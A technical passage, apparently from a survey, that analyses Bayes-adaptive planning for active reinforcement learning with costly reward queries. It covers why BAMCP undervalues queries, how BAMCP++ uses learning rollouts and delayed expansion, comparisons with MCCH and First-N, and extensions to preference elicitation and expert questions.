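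A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives extra weight to success probabilities near 0 and 1, so one answer changes the belief a lot. A success raises an arm's mean from 0.5 to 0.75, and a failure lowers it to 0.25. An agent that queries once, keeps the arm after a success and switches after a failure expects an average reward of 0.625 in each later round, compared with 0.5 if it never queries. Under this prior, the expected net gain from a single query is therefore 0.125(T − 1) − 0.5, which is positive for T ≥ 6 and reaches 3.1 at T = 30 and 5.6 at T = 50.

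At both of these horizons, the Bayes-optimal agent is certain to query in the first few rounds. BAMCP almost never queried at T = 30 and did so only with low probability at T = 50. Its returns were closer to those of random play than to those of an agent that always pulls the better arm. The expected totals for the real arms show how much it could have gained:

| Policy | T = 15 | T = 30 | T = 50 |
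|---|---|---|---|
| Pull arms at random, never query | 7.5 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Query once, then follow the answer | 9.5 | 19.7 | 33.3 |
| Always pull the better arm, never query | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |

One query points to the better arm with probability 0.8, so the average reward in each later round is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Schulze and Evans report that BAMCP exploited the few answers it received, but rarely queried because it undervalued queries.

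### How consistent the simulated follow-up must be

The earlier example with the safe and risky arms shows how a search can undervalue a query. The first answer is equally likely to raise the risky arm's mean to 0.68 or lower it to 0.32. The safe arm gives 0.5, so either way one arm is then better by 0.18.

Suppose that in each later round of a simulation, the simulated agent picks the better arm with probability ρ. Its expected reward per round is then

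- 0.68ρ + 0.5(1 − ρ) = 0.5 + 0.18ρ after a success;
- 0.5ρ + 0.32(1 − ρ) = 0.32 + 0.18ρ after a failure.

The average is 0.41 + 0.18ρ. Without a query, the agent expects 0.5 whichever arm it pulls, so the query appears to add 0.18ρ − 0.09 per round. Over the T − 1 later rounds, and after subtracting the query cost, the apparent net gain is

(T − 1)(0.18ρ − 0.09) − 0.5.

If the follow-up is perfect, ρ = 1 and the formula gives the true gain of 0.09(T − 1) − 0.5. If the follow-up is random, ρ = 0.5 and the first term is zero, so the query appears to lose 0.5 however many rounds remain.

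Setting the formula to zero shows that a query looks worthwhile only if ρ is above 0.5 + 2.78/(T − 1). In the bandit that Schulze and Evans tested, the arms differ by 0.25 after the first answer, so the threshold is lower, at 0.5 + 2/(T − 1):

| Rounds (T) | Threshold for ρ, safe and risky arms | Threshold for ρ, Schulze and Evans's bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
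| 30 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

For querying to be optimal at T = 30, the agent's follow-up only has to be somewhat better than a coin toss. Schulze and Evans say that querying is optimal only if the agent then "performs flawlessly", which is close to true for very short horizons. If this simple model is right, BAMCP's simulated follow-up must have been nearly random. The model's threshold is lower at T = 50, which fits the fact that BAMCP queried a little more often there. But Schulze and Evans did not measure ρ, so the agreement is only suggestive.

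The BAMCP++ paper shows how long the wrong estimate can last. At T = 15, querying once in the first round has a true net gain of 1.25, but after 100,000 simulations the search still rated not querying as better. The paper uses this result to explain why even BAMCP++, its improved planner, does poorly at short horizons.

### The vicious circle

BAMCP can learn to choose differently after each answer only inside the search tree. Beyond it, the rollout policy ignores the answers in the current simulation because it learns only from the agent's real experience. Schulze and Evans note that even if a simulated arm has given a big reward ten times out of ten, the rollout is just as likely to choose the other arm.

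Information has no value in a rollout that ignores the simulated answer, because the means that could follow the answer average out to the current mean. For example, a rollout that always picks the risky arm earns 0.68 per round after a success and 0.32 after a failure, which averages 0.5, the same as without the query.

Therefore, only the rounds inside the tree can offset the query cost. In Schulze and Evans's bandit, each correct choice there offsets the cost by 0.125 on average, so the search must choose correctly for at least five rounds after the query for the query to look worthwhile. In the example with the safe and risky arms, it needs six. Lengthening the horizon doesn't help by itself, because it mostly adds rollout rounds. This doesn't explain why BAMCP occasionally queries at T = 50. One possible cause is noise, since longer rollouts make the estimates less reliable and a query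 may sometimes look better by chance.

Schulze and Evans describe the result as a vicious circle:

1. The rollout policy can learn about rewards only if the agent makes real queries.
2. The agent makes real queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns.
3. Simulated queries lead to higher returns only if the rest of the simulation exploits the answers, and random rollouts don't.

The rollout policy always has data to learn from when rewards are free, but with paid queries it starts with no reward data and may never get any.

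Even if the agent happened to make a real query, the search would still undervalue the next one. The answer would teach the rollout policy which arm to prefer, but this would raise simulated returns equally with and without another query. That query would therefore still appear to bring no benefit beyond the tree to offset its cost. To value queries properly, the rollout has to respond to answers it receives during the simulation.

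### Why more simulations help so slowly

The tree grows with every simulation, so in principle it eventually covers enough rounds to show that a query is worthwhile. But working out what to do after an answer takes a great many simulations, and the search allocates very few to query moves.

Each simulation draws its own success probabilities for the arms, so returns vary widely. In Schulze and Evans's bandit with T = 30, the return after the first query has a standard deviation of about 6.7 if the rollout picks arms at random. Pulling the better arm in the next round raises the expected return by only 0.25. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the search needs more than 5,000 simulations of each arm at every node where it chooses between them.

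If random follow-up makes both query moves look 0.5 worse than the unqueried pulls, then with u = 3 and 200,000 simulations, UCT's scores balance when each query move has received fewer than 400 simulations. Those simulations are split between the two possible answers, so the search has too little data to improve its choices after a query, and its estimate of the query's value stays low and noisy. Schulze and Evans also report that UCT often avoids query moves because their value is hard to recognise from noisy rollouts.

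A larger u would send more simulations to the query moves, but it would also make UCT choose more evenly between good and bad arms after the answer, which lowers ρ. The search averages all the returns below a node, so these exploratory mistakes lower the query's estimated value.

Later queries are even harder to value. In this bandit, after the first answer, one further answer about either arm can at most make the two arms equally good, so a second query is worthwhile only as preparation for a third. For example, if the first query at T = 30 shows a success, the agent could query the same arm again and, if the answer is a failure, query the other arm. This plan has a net gain of about 0.22, but the search can find it only if it chooses well after two more answers.

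Part of the problem is that UCT is designed to collect high returns during the search. Guez and colleagues point out that simulated reward has no value in itself, so a method designed only to identify the best move would in theory be more appropriate. Changing the formula for the exploration bonus may not be enough. Orseau and Munos proved that the rule used in the Go program AlphaGo also needs a number of simulations that grows doubly exponentially with depth on their chain of decisions, where stopping early looks better than continuing. Their proof assumes that AlphaGo's policy network gives both actions equal weight, and a network that already favoured the right action could shorten the search.

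The search tree also can't apply value estimates from one history to similar ones. Guez, Heess and colleagues note in *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation* that BAMCP stores a separate value for each history, so the number of simulations it needs grows exponentially with search depth. They tested BAMCP on a choice between an arm with a known success probability of 0.2 and an unknown arm, with free observations. A planner that shared its estimates between similar beliefs learned to make good decisions with considerably fewer simulations. Merging histories with identical beliefs had earlier helped BAMCP only marginally, so the benefit probably came from generalising between similar but not identical beliefs.

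### Does BAMCP fail only when queries cost money?

Schulze and Evans also tested BAMCP on longer versions of Double-Loop, one of the environments where it had done well with free rewards. The agent knows the rewards but has to learn where its actions lead. From the starting state it can enter either of two loops. In one, every action moves the agent towards a small reward. The other ends in a larger reward, but a wrong action sends the agent back to the start with nothing.

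Schulze and Evans lengthened the loops from four to ten, using u = 3 and 10,000 simulations as in the earlier work. BAMCP then performed no better than a simple Q-learner, which does no planning.

Their explanation resembles the one for the bandit. Suppose the agent has tried both loops and believes the reward at the end of the difficult one is probably lower than the easy loop's. Going there is still worthwhile if the agent can return many times should the reward turn out to be higher. But unless the simulations include those return visits, the search counts only what the agent loses by finding out.

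The test doesn't isolate this cause, because longer loops are also harder to search. Each state has two actions, so the chance that random actions complete the difficult loop halves with each added state and is 64 times smaller at length ten than at length four. BAMCP might have failed because its 10,000 simulations rarely reached the larger reward.

BAMCP's success on the original Double-Loop may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compared algorithms on many randomly generated versions of standard environments. The table shows the best score for each algorithm when the agent had the correct prior:

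| Algorithm | Double-Loop | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.79 | 31.12 |
| Best estimate, with the best-scoring rate of random actions | 3.05 | 40.62 |
| BAMCP | 3.11 | 35.56 |
| Best algorithm | 3.11 | 42.47 |

On Double-Loop, BAMCP had the highest score, but the margins of error were about 0.07 and even random actions came within about 10% of that score. Chain has five states in a row, with the best rewards in the last one, and an action can send the agent back to the beginning. BAMCP did clearly worse on Chain than an agent that always took the best action according to its current estimate of the environment. That agent did not plan its exploration, since its best-scoring rate of random actions on Chain was zero.

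Agents that learn to explore by training on many related tasks provide cleaner evidence about the early loss of reward. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) trained agents on bandits in which one arm always gave 0.5 and the others averaged 0 across bandits. Rewards were free to observe. Over 100 pulls, the best strategy was to give up some reward at first by trying the other arms, then keep pulling the best one.

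RL², a standard method that trains a neural network with memory to maximise total reward, failed in four of five training runs, learning to pull only the sure arm and earning exactly 50. When Norman and Clune changed the sure arm's reward from 0.5 to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, RL² did well. The number of pulls and the need to find the best arm were unchanged, which suggests that having to give up reward early caused the failures.

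Norman and Clune trace the failure to a circular problem like BAMCP's. At the start of training, the network can't reliably return to a good arm it has found, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training teaches it to avoid exploring, so it never gets the information it needs to learn to exploit. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020). In their example, a robot chef has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it can find them.

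BAMCP's difficulty is therefore not unique to paid queries. It can arise whenever an agent must give up reward early and can recover it only through long, consistent exploitation, and the method judges whether this is worthwhile from simulated or early behaviour that doesn't yet exploit consistently. Paid queries do prevent the agent from learning from rewards it sees without querying. In Norman and Clune's bandit, ordinary Thompson sampling earned 123 on average because every pull showed it a reward, but with paid rewards it would never query.

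## How does BAMCP++ change the search, and how well does it perform?

BAMCP undervalues queries because its rollouts don't use the answers that the simulated agent has paid for. Schulze and Evans built BAMCP++ to correct this. It keeps BAMCP's root sampling, query moves and UCT rule, but its rollout policy learns during each simulation, and it runs several rollouts from a new node before expanding the tree there.

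### Rollouts that learn from simulated answers

BAMCP already has a Q-learner that it trains on the agent's real experience. BAMCP++ keeps this learner, Q_M, and makes a temporary copy of it, Q_π, for each simulation. One simulation has five steps:

1. BAMCP++ draws an environment θ from the agent's current belief and sets Q_π equal to Q_M.
2. Inside the tree, UCT chooses among the moves (a, 0) and (a, 1), as in BAMCP.
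3. If the move is a query, the search draws a reward from θ, subtracts c from the return, and updates Q_π with the reward.
4. Beyond the tree, the rollout chooses unqueried actions according to Q_π until the simulation ends.
5. The search adds the return to the averages along the path and discards Q_π.

After the last simulation, the agent makes the best move in the real environment. If that move is a query, the agent also updates Q_M with the real answer, so the next search starts from better estimates.

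Schulze and Evans call these "episodic rollouts". A simulation can contain many episodes in the same sampled environment, and Q_π gradually learns a better policy for it.

In a bandit, a Q-learning update moves an arm's estimate part of the way towards the observed reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, it moves halfway. If both arms' estimates start at 0.5, a simulated success on arm 1 raises its estimate to 0.75, and a failure lowers it to 0.25. These values happen to equal the posterior means under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior in Schulze and Evans's bandit.

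The rollout then samples an arm from a Boltzmann distribution, with each arm's probability proportional to exp(estimate / temperature). At a lower temperature, the rollout picks the arm with the higher estimate more often. When the two estimates differ by 0.25, it picks that arm with probability 0.56 at a temperature of 1, and 0.92 at a temperature of 0.1.

In the simple model from the previous section, a query looks worthwhile at T = 30 if the simulated agent later picks the better arm with a probability above 0.57. The pseudocode shows no temperature, which taken literally means a temperature of 1. The probability is then just below 0.57 after one answer, although later answers in the same simulation can widen the gap between the estimates. At a temperature of 0.1, the rollouts alone give the query an apparent net gain of 2.6, close to the true 3.1, even if the tree contains nothing beyond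 the query.

This breaks the vicious circle, because the rollouts can exploit simulated answers before the agent has made any real query. The rollouts still don't give the simulated agent information it shouldn't have, because Q_π learns only from rewards that the simulated agent queried, and those are already part of the history at its node. The search must also discard Q_π after each simulation, because otherwise answers from one sampled environment would influence choices in another.

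The pseudocode for BAMCP++ has two lines in an order that conflicts with the paper's text. After a query, the pseudocode plays out the rest of the simulation and only then updates Q_π. A program that followed this order would finish each rollout before Q_π had learned from the queries earlier in that simulation, and the next simulation would reset Q_π. The rollouts would then ignore simulated answers, as BAMCP's do. The method works as the text describes only if the program updates Q_π before continuing the simulation.

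### Waiting before the tree grows

BAMCP adds a node to the tree and uses UCT to choose among the node's moves on the next visit. With "delayed tree expansion", BAMCP++ first collects the results of several rollouts from the node. Schulze and Evans introduced the delay to keep UCT from abandoning queries too early based on noisy returns.

In the bandit with T = 30, random rollouts have a standard deviation of about 6.7, so one unlucky rollout can easily hide a net gain of 3.1. Averaging 25 rollouts reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3.

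The delay also affects which actions go into the average. A new node in a two-armed bandit has four actions, and UCT tries each at least once, including pulls of an arm that has just failed. During the delay, the rollout policy selects the actions instead, and it favours the arm with the better simulated record.

However, waiting makes the tree smaller. If every node needs 25 rollouts before it can grow, 200,000 simulations can expand at most 8,000 nodes. This would hurt BAMCP, which can exploit simulated answers only inside the tree. A shallow tree hurts BAMCP++ less because it can also exploit them in its rollouts. The two changes probably work best together, but Schulze and Evans tested only the combination, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes.

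They chose the length of the delay by grid search. The delay doesn't appear in the pseudocode, which treats a node as new only if its visit count is zero. Implementing it would mean checking instead whether the count is below some threshold.

### Convergence and computing time

Neither change affects what the search converges to. Schulze and Evans point out that UCT eventually covers the whole space of possible histories, so they can change the rollout policy freely. Once the tree contains a complete path to the last round, a simulation along that path needs no rollout. Early rollout returns stay in the averages, but their weight shrinks towards zero as simulations accumulate. A fixed delay postpones adding each node by only a finite number of visits. BAMCP++ therefore has the same convergence guarantee as BAMCP, which still relies on the original UCT proof and its gap.

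But the tree is far from complete in practice, and the example from Coquelin and Munos shows how long UCT can take to settle on the best branch. Learning rollouts can improve the agent's choices in the meantime.

BAMCP++ also makes each simulation slower. It starts a separate Q-learner for every simulation and updates it after each simulated query, whereas BAMCP's rollouts only look up estimates that the agent has already learned. Guez and colleagues had considered rollout policies that depend on the sampled environment, but warned that these usually require more computation. Tucker and colleagues left BAMCP++ out of their main experiments because it needs much more computation.

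Schulze and Evans gave BAMCP and BAMCP++ the same number of simulations, not the same computing time, so some of the advantage of BAMCP++ could come from doing more work per simulation. The gap on the bandit is probably too large for this to be the main explanation, since BAMCP would need many more simulations to learn what to do after a query.

Schulze and Evans compare BAMCP++ to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that also uses a fast learner to guide its simulations. AlphaZero trains a neural network to predict the results of its searches, so the network improves from one search to the next. In BAMCP++, Q_π relearns from simulated answers in every simulation, and only real queries improve its starting point.

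### Results on the two-armed bandit

Schulze and Evans ran BAMCP++ on the same bandit as BAMCP. With more than 15 rounds, its average return was mostly close to the return of an informed policy (one that always pulls the better arm) minus the cost of three queries.

Subtracting three queries makes the comparison fairer, but the result is still more than a learner can expect. A learner sometimes pulls the worse arm while it is finding out which is better, and it may end up choosing the wrong one. To see how much this matters, suppose an agent knows that one arm has a success probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, but considers either equally likely to be the better one. Solving the Bellman equation for this agent gives the highest return that any learner could average on these arms if the better one is chosen by a coin toss:

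| Rounds (T) | Never query | Best possible learner | Informed policy minus three queries | Informed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 30.5 | 32.0 |

At T = 30, the best possible learner makes about three queries on average, so an allowance of three is reasonable. That learner still earns 1.5 less than the benchmark because of its wrong pulls. BAMCP++ starts with a vaguer prior, so its true average must also be below the benchmark. If its returns were close to the benchmark, they were also close to the best a learner could achieve, which supports calling them "near-optimal" for these horizons. The precision is limited because an average over 100 runs at T = 30 would have a standard error of nearly half a point.

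BAMCP++ does much worse at short horizons. At T = 12, one query has an expected net gain of 0.875 under the agent's prior, and on the actual arms it would raise the expected return from 6.0 to 7.5. The Bayes-optimal agent would query here, but Schulze and Evans report that BAMCP++ performs poorly. Its search still underestimates the query's value at T = 15.

The simple model may explain why the horizon matters so much. In that model, a query is worthwhile only if the agent's probability of picking the better arm is above 0.68 at T = 12, or above 0.57 at T = 30. BAMCP++'s simulated agent may have picked the better arm with a probability a little over 0.6, which would justify a query over the long horizon but not the short one. That would roughly match BAMCP++'s results, but it is only a guess.

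A comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy would have made the test much more informative. Computing that policy exactly at T = 40 takes only about 400,000 short calculations, which is less work than simulating the roughly eight million pulls BAMCP++ uses for its first decision alone.

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* argues that researchers commonly underestimate how large a two-armed problem they can solve exactly. It also recommends evaluating other policies by backward recursion, which gives their expected returns without the random error of simulated runs. Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with the exact solution on bandits where observing rewards is free, including one with eight arms. Comparing BAMCP++ with an exact solution would show how much return it loses and whether it queries too little or too much.

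### Querying only at the fork

Late Fork tests whether the agent can avoid useless queries. Schulze and Evans used a version with N = 2, in which two unavoidable actions lead to a fork with two choices. In one condition, the agent knew all the transitions. In the other, it knew which actions each state offered, and therefore which were unavoidable, but not where they led. The query cost was again 0.5, and each result was an average over 50 runs.

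In Late Fork, BAMCP++ came close to the informed policy's return when it had more than 17 episodes, compared with more than 15 rounds in the bandit. Each Late Fork episode has three steps, so simulations were about three times as long for the same number of choices, but this barely raised the horizon that BAMCP++ needed.

With 20 episodes, BAMCP++'s probability of querying alternated between zero at the unavoidable actions and a positive value at the fork. The positive values show that it could tell useful queries from useless ones. The zeros alone would be weak evidence of this, because an agent that never queries would also produce them.

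Schulze and Evans say that the Bayes-optimal agent follows the same pattern. They are right, but matching this pattern doesn't show whether BAMCP++ queried the right number of times. When the transitions are known, Late Fork is equivalent to a two-armed bandit, so the answer could have been computed exactly here as well.

### Two simpler ways to decide when to query

BAMCP++ is complicated and slow, so it needs to do better than simple query rules. Schulze and Evans compared it with two such rules, each combined with a Q-learner that sometimes tries random actions.

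Simulated Query Rollout tunes rules such as First-N, in which the agent queries the reward on its first N visits to each state-action pair. After N queries, the agent no longer picks that pair when exploring at random, but it can still choose the pair for its estimated value. A programmer can set N by trial and error or from knowledge of how variable the rewards are.

Krueger and colleagues introduced the other rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH), for bandits. It compares the cost of changing the agent's mind about the best arm with what the agent might lose by being wrong. The agent queries if

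c · m̂ < α · (expected regret from committing now),

where α is a constant that controls how readily it queries. The expected regret is the reward that the agent expects to lose, under its belief, if it pulls its current best arm for all remaining rounds. The number m̂ estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up:

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 · minᵢ((Tᵢ + 1) · Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉}.

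Here Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried arm i, Δ̂ᵢ is the estimated gap between that arm and the best one, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The product (Tᵢ + 1) · Δ̂ᵢ is roughly the number of extra successes arm i needs to catch up. Squaring it makes sense because random ups and downs typically take about k² steps to add up to a change of k.

Suppose the agent has queried each of two arms nine times, a query costs 2, and α = 1. If the estimated gap is 0.1, then m̂ is 2, and changing the agent's mind would cost about 4. With 1,000 rounds left and an expected loss of 0.05 per round, committing now would lose 50 in expectation, so the agent queries. If the gap is 0.3, m̂ rises to 18 and the cost to 36. The arms are easier to tell apart, so the expected loss might be 0.005 per round, or 5 in total, and the agent commits.

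This rule looks several queries ahead, so it avoids the main mistake of greedy rules. It also takes very little computation. But m̂ is only a rough estimate, and the rule doesn't account for which answers would make later queries unnecessary.

Krueger and colleagues tested MCCH over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three alternatives:

- a "knowledge gradient" rule, which estimates the value of several queries in a row using normal distributions;
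- querying with probability 1/t in round t;
- querying until the underlying bandit algorithm selects only one arm.

The last two ignore the query cost, and both sometimes did poorly. MCCH "never quite beats the other algorithms", but it performed more consistently when the cost changed. In another test, with six arms and a query cost of 2, MCCH had slightly lower regret than a rule that stopped querying at a preset time. Its results also depended much less on the choice of α than the other rule's did on its stopping time.

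MCCH later did better than BAMCP++ on the bandit that Schulze and Evans had used. Tucker and colleagues also found that at shorter horizons, where BAMCP++ performed no better than chance, MCCH's returns stayed close to those of the informed policy minus the cost of three queries.

Tucker and colleagues also tested Fixed-N, which makes a preset total number of queries at the beginning. At its usual setting, it did worse than chance. Its formula gives about 82 queries at T = 30, so the agent pays in every round and can expect a net reward of at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for random pulls without queries. When they changed a constant in the formula to reduce querying, Fixed-N did about as well as MCCH and BAMCP++, or better.

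A bandit this small therefore doesn't need a tree search. But in larger tests, MCCH commits to an arm earlier than the rules that Tucker and colleagues developed, and it chooses the wrong arm more often. The stronger argument for BAMCP++ is that, unlike MCCH and First-N, it can choose which states to query in an MDP.

To use MCCH in MDPs, Schulze and Evans changed the rule so that the agent queries whenever

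c · μ < E · (Q_max − V̄).

E is the number of episodes left, Q_max is an upper bound on the return of the best policy in one episode, and V̄ is the value of the best policy the agent knows. The number of queries needed to change the agent's mind is hard to estimate in an MDP, so BAMCP++ replaces it with a constant μ, which has to be tuned.

This version loses much of what made MCCH useful. The inequality doesn't depend on the current state or action, so at any given moment the agent queries either everywhere or nowhere. If the best policy earns less than the upper bound Q_max, the gap between the two never closes, and the agent keeps querying until few episodes remain. With c = 0.5, μ = 10 and a gap of 0.5 per episode, it would stop only when ten episodes were left. Poor results for this rule are therefore weak evidence against the bandit version.

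### Random MDPs and longer horizons

Schulze and Evans generated 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions, and ran each for 100 time steps. They also used Early Fork and Late Fork with N = 4 and N = 5. BAMCP++ always ran 200,000 simulations per step.

They tuned BAMCP++ and First-N only on random MDPs and kept the same settings for the Fork environments. MCCH did so badly under this arrangement that they tuned it separately for each environment. The table shows mean returns for some of the tests, with standard deviations in brackets:

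| Environment | BAMCP++ | First-N | MCCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | **60.2** (8.8) | 55.7 (16) | 48.5 (17) |
| Late Fork, N = 4, 30 episodes | **28.2** (0.7) | 26.1 (2.9) | 25.1 (9.0) |
| Late Fork, N = 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 (0.7) | **46.3** (7.6) | 41.7 (12) |
| Early Fork, N = 5, 30 episodes | **23.8** (3.7) | 23.7 (2.5) | 22.8 (10) |
| Early Fork, N = 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 (6.9) | **42.9** (5.5) | 39.3 (16) |

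On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more than First-N without making more queries, which suggests that it chose better places to query. Its lead of 4.5 is uncertain, because the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 if the standard deviations describe the variation between the 25 MDPs and the results were independent. Running both algorithms on the same MDPs should make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't give the paired differences.

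This test also favours BAMCP++ because its prior was exactly the distribution that generated the MDPs. An agent in a real task would rarely have such an accurate prior. First-N benefited somewhat from the same distribution because N was tuned to it, but First-N could not use the distribution to interpret individual answers.

In the Fork environments, BAMCP++ had the highest average in every test with 30 episodes, while First-N had the highest in every test with 50. The reversal is easier to understand from how far each method fell below the maximum return, which is 1 per episode:

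| Environment | BAMCP++, 30 episodes | BAMCP++, 50 episodes | First-N, 30 episodes | First-N, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork, N = 4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Late Fork, N = 5 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Early Fork, N = 4 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Early Fork, N = 5 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

First-N loses about the same amount over 30 episodes as over 50. It makes many useless queries at the start, but the number doesn't grow when the task gets longer, and the agent then has more episodes in which to use the answers. BAMCP++ loses less than First-N over 30 episodes, but its losses more than double when the task is extended to 50.

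Schulze and Evans attribute this to the fixed number of simulations. Early Fork with N = 5 and 50 episodes has ten states and 250 time steps, so its search tree is much larger than in the shorter tests. With the same 200,000 simulations per step, the search samples a much smaller fraction of the tree and is less likely to find a good way to explore. Early Fork is especially hard because the agent may need several answers along a route before it has reason to switch.

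The explanation is plausible, but Schulze and Evans reported no test with a larger simulation budget, which could confirm it. Another possible cause is that they had tuned the exploration constant and the expansion delay on 100-step tasks, and these settings may not suit 250 steps. A third is that the prior was wrong for the Fork environments, which are deterministic, because it came from random MDPs with uncertain transitions.

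In the two-armed bandit, a longer horizon helped BAMCP++ because the agent could use each answer more often. The Fork results suggest that this benefit can disappear when a longer horizon also makes each simulation much longer. Increasing the simulation budget to compensate would take a lot of computation, since one run of the 250-step task already requires about six billion simulated steps if every simulation runs to the end.

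First-N's strong results depend partly on the choice of tasks, as Schulze and Evans acknowledge. All the rewards were 0 or 1, which limits their variance, and the best actions rarely had nearly equal values, so one value of N could work well on every task. If one action's reward had a variance of 1 and another's had a variance of 1,000, the agent would need 1,000 times as many observations to estimate the second as precisely as the first, and no single N could suit both.

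A preset number of queries can also become a disadvantage over long horizons. In experiments with up to several thousand rounds, Schur and colleagues found that Fixed-N's regret grew faster than the regret of rules that adapt to the answers, which they attribute to too much exploration. Fixed-N's query count grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the horizon, whereas Schulze and Evans used the same N for 30 and 50 episodes. First-N's advantage in Schulze and Evans's longer tests therefore may not extend to much longer tasks.

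## Can the agent plan questions other than asking for the current reward?

In active reinforcement learning as defined so far, the agent can ask only about the reward of its current action, and the answer is immediate and correct. Planning over beliefs requires none of these restrictions. To plan with any question q, the agent needs to know what q costs and how likely each answer o would be in each environment θ that it considers possible. When it hears the answer, it updates its belief by

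b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(o | q, θ).

For a reward query, o is the observed reward. For other questions, only the last factor changes, but choosing which question to ask can become much harder.

### Questions about a person's preferences

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) is about a system that must make one decision for a user. The probability of each outcome under each decision is known, but how much the user values each outcome is not. The system's belief is a probability density over utility functions, which give each outcome a value between 0 and 1.

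The system asks "standard gamble" questions, such as whether the user would prefer a particular outcome for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so a user who prefers the certain outcome values it at l or more. In the POMDP, the hidden state is the user's utility function. Each question is an action with a cost, and each decision ends the process and yields its expected utility. The system can ask about an outcome without first causing it, which an agent limited to reward queries can't do.

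One example has seven outcomes, six of them arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes in the ring at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the system doesn't know which two the user prefers. For each neighbouring pair, one decision gives either outcome with equal probability. A seventh decision guarantees the seventh outcome, a safe one worth about 0.75.

If the system learns that the user likes outcome 2, two pairs remain possible. Choosing one of them gives an expected utility of (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, still below 0.75. No single answer can change the decision, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. But two or three well-chosen questions identify the pair. At Boutilier's price of 0.02 per question, they cost about 0.05 on average and raise the expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95, ignoring errors and discounting. Boutilier's planner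 asks a series of questions here.

The planner represents its belief as a weighted mixture of simple densities. It learns approximate values for questions offline by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to sampled beliefs. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this learning took more than three hours, but the planner could then choose each question in hundredths of a second.

The planner values a question under a mixture by averaging its values under the components. This is exact only if the same later plan is best for every component, though Boutilier presents it as exact. Suppose the user is equally likely to want A or B, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A question that reveals nothing leaves the expected utility at 0.5, but averaging gives 1 minus the question's cost, as if the system would then know what the user wants. In Boutilier's tests, the system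 sometimes kept asking questions when it already knew enough to decide. Boutilier attributes this to errors in the approximated values, but the averaging could also have contributed.

### Asking an expert what to do

People often find it easier to say what an agent should do than to give a numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, Doshi, Pineau and Roy study an agent that doesn't fully know the rewards, the transitions or how its observations depend on the hidden state. It can ask an expert, "I think this is the best action. Should I do it?" If the expert says no, it keeps proposing its next choice until the expert agrees.

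The agent's belief is a weighted set of sampled POMDPs. It solves each one approximately and finds how much each action would lose if that sample were correct. For action a, the average loss is the Bayes risk:

Risk(a) = Σₘ p(m) · [Qₘ(best action in m) − Qₘ(a)].

Here p(m) is the probability of model m, and Qₘ is the expected return in m after taking an action and then behaving optimally. The agent finds the action with the lowest risk. If that risk is higher than the cost of a question, ξ, it asks the expert; otherwise it takes the action.

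This rule avoids planning over future beliefs, but it counts only the loss from the current action. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) explain in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* that the rule treats uncertainty about the model as if it will disappear after the next step. The agent therefore never takes an ordinary action to learn about the model, and it ignores the benefit of an answer in later steps.

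This shortcut can lose a lot of reward. In the earlier example with the safe and risky arms, suppose an expert knows which arm is better and charges 0.5 to answer. At b = 0.5, either arm has a 50% chance of losing 0.3 compared with the better one, so the Bayes risk is 0.15. Because this is less than the price, the agent never asks, however many rounds remain. Over 20 rounds, the answer would be worth 3, so an agent that planned fully would gain 2.5 by asking once.

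The performance guarantee allows for such losses. With high probability, each action loses at most ξ in expectation, but these losses can add up to ξ/(1 − γ), which is 20ξ when the discount factor γ is 0.95.

In a small dialogue task where the unknown reward had four possible levels, Doshi and colleagues could solve the full planning problem, and the Bayes-risk rule did about as well as the full solution. With 48 levels, standard solvers no longer found good solutions. The rule still worked on larger problems with continuous unknowns. This table shows how far each agent's average reward fell below the optimum:

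| Problem | Learns and asks | Learns without asking | No learning | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 | 2 |
| Shuttle | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8 |
| Gridworld-5 | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 | 26 |
| Hallway | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57 |

Some of the improvement comes from following the expert's advice, since the agent takes the recommended action after each question. In the initial version of the Hallway experiment, the agent still asked at nearly every step after 50 attempts. The Hallway result in the table comes from a version in which the researchers told the agent which states could follow each other.

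### When the answer may be wrong

If the answerer can make mistakes, the factor P(o | q, θ) changes. An answer that would rule out an environment if answers were always correct then only makes that environment less likely.

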